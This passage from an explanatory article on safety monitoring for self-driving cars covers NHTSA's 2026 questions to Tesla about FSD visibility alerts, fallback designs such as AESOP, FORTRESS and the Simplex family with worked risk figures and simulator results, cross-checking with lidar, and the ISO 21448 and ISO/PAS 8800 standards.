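On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by August 12. It still described the defect as alleged. Many of the questions would suit any assurance monitor:

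- How much time passes between the moment an obscured view first appears, the moment the system recognizes it, the alert and the disengagement?
- At what confidence value does the system alert the driver?
- How many true and false positives and negatives did two versions of the detection software produce?
- Did changes intended to reduce false detections and needless braking cause the system to miss more real problems?

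NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a correct alert can fail if the driver doesn't notice it. The agency writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that poor visibility had impaired the system or that they needed to intervene. It asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including Elon Musk's "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." It also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us."

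The nine crashes show that late or missing warnings about poor visibility occur outside simulators, but not how often the monitor works. If it warned drivers in time in 95 of 100 dangerous situations, most crashes would still come from the other five, and a crash investigation would find mainly failed warnings. The counts that NHTSA requested could supply the missing figures if Tesla's test data resemble real driving.

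### Asking a larger model for a second judgment

A car could instead pass a difficult scene to a slower, more capable model. Hodge and colleagues describe two such systems for robots. AESOP compares the current situation with previous experience, and when something unfamiliar could cause a failure, it uses a large language model to select a fallback. FORTRESS uses large pretrained models to generate fallback plans as the robot moves. Its planner searches for a path to a safe goal around forbidden areas.

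Checking each alarm with a second, larger model could remove many false alarms. Suppose a fast monitor raises 110 alarms, of which 10 are correct, and the larger model confirms 8 of those 10 and 20 of the 100 false ones. The share of correct alarms rises from 9% to 29%, but the car ignores two real dangers that the first monitor caught. This 20% miss rate may be optimistic, since the vision-language observer tested on road hazards in 2026 missed a slightly larger share.

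The car also has to stay safe while it waits. If the model takes two seconds to respond, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 meters. Pulling onto the shoulder may no longer be possible by then, so the car has to slow down early enough that every option is still available when the response arrives. If the first network failed because glare blinded the camera, a larger model given the same image cannot recover the missing details.

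FORTRESS treats a plan as safe if it does not come close to a known failure. This works for dangers that resemble earlier ones, but an unfamiliar danger may be far from every known failure. The larger model can suggest a sensible response, but it doesn't guarantee that the response is safe.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in 2001, lets engineers use a complex controller without having to trust it. The complex controller drives in normal conditions, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the next proposed action. If not, the monitor rejects the action and the simple controller takes over.

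Suppose the simple controller can only brake in a straight line. At 40 meters from a wall, the speed limit is about 73 km/h, as in the earlier braking example, so the monitor lets the network keep driving at 60 km/h. The limit falls as the car approaches the wall, and the simple controller takes over while the car can still stop. This decision depends on distance and speed, not the network's confidence, so an overconfident network can't delay the braking.

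Hodge and colleagues mention a similar design for a controller trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The design calculates which states the system could reach within a short time and switches to a safety controller if any of them could be unsafe.

All this assumes that the monitor knows where the wall is. If the monitor gets that information from the same camera network as the main controller, both will miss the same obstacle. Perception Simplex, an earlier system by Ayoosh Bansal and colleagues, therefore adds a separate obstacle detector that uses lidar and simple geometry instead of a learned network. It can guarantee to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

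y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 meters, the detector would find an obstacle 0.7 meters high from 50 meters away, but one 0.4 meters high only from 20 meters. The car could stop within those distances from about 83 km/h and 49 km/h. The height of the smallest obstacle that matters thus sets the highest speed at which the guarantee holds.

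### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can be too cautious. It responds to an obstacle in the next lane as if it were in the car's own lane, and its only response is a full stop. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the two layers exchange information to reduce needless stops.

When the main system proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer first sends it the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the safety check, the car follows it. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. Replanning cannot weaken the guarantee, because the new plan must pass the same check as the original.

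The safety layer can also use the main system's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to respond. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighboring lanes and ignores the rest. This is riskier because the lane estimate comes from an unverified network. According to Bansal and colleagues, certification standards for cars and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from using such information.

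The proof allows it only if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other, directly or through other functions. If only the obstacle detector fails, the lane information is still correct and the car stays safe.

The risk rises if both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car's final decision unsafe, f₂ the same for an obstacle error, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both detectors fail, the probability of an unsafe decision is f₁ for Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the results are:

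| What fails | Main system alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector only | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Lane detector only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 92% | 20% | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal and outside the guarantee of either design. In this example the risk is far from marginal, and how much it matters depends on how often both detectors fail together. In the researchers' experiments, one end-to-end driving model, TransFuser++, produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an error in a shared part of the model could corrupt both outputs at once, even though neither depends on the other.

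They tested the design in the CARLA simulator with a parked obstacle and no traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the model's actions on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. Each setting had ten runs:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: crashes | Obstacle near the car's lane: crashes | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main system alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
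| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information prevented most of the needless stops without causing a crash. But only the obstacle detector failed in these tests, so they did not cover the case in which sharing information adds risk. TransFuser++ could not accept a request for a new plan, so Bansal and colleagues tested such requests in another simulator, nuPlan, and no test combined both directions of information sharing. In nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 routes when it received the obstacle's position.

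The guarantee also requires working sensors and stationary obstacles, although Bansal and colleagues point out that it still holds if an obstacle moves away from the car. It does not cover a person crossing the road, so it would not have applied to the woman in Tempe.

### Checking with another sensor instead of a confidence score

Most confidence monitors use the same image as the network they check. If a camera image shows no visible edge between a gray truck and a gray sky, this affects the detector, its confidence score and any embedding of the frame. Lidar does not need that edge because it measures the distance to the truck directly.

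Suppose a camera system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a lidar check misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same obstacle once in 100,000. A confidence score would have to flag 99% of the camera's misses to do as well. The results for TRIM and the runway monitors fall far short of that at a tolerable false alarm rate.

Much of this advantage can disappear when both sensors fail for the same reason. If dense fog hides one obstacle in 10,000 from both sensors, the combined miss rate is at least one in 10,000, ten times the rate if their misses were unrelated. Engineers therefore have to test both sensors in the same bad conditions instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

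A second sensor also does not replace every monitor. Lidar geometry can establish that something is in the road, so the case for an independent check on obstacles is strong. But Perception Simplex does not check what the object is, and lidar cannot reliably read the number on a speed-limit sign. Confidence estimates, perhaps combined with a map, therefore remain useful for signs, traffic lights and other things whose meaning depends on their appearance.

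### Monitoring duties under the ISO standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as when a camera network misreads a scene in glare. Manufacturers who follow it look for these hazards before release and keep watching for new ones once the cars are in use. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including safety measures during operation. Neither document prescribes a particular confidence monitor.

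This kind of monitoring covers a whole fleet over months and depends on records that let a manufacturer recognize related failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. The agency believes these limits could have led to under-reporting of the crashes it is investigating.
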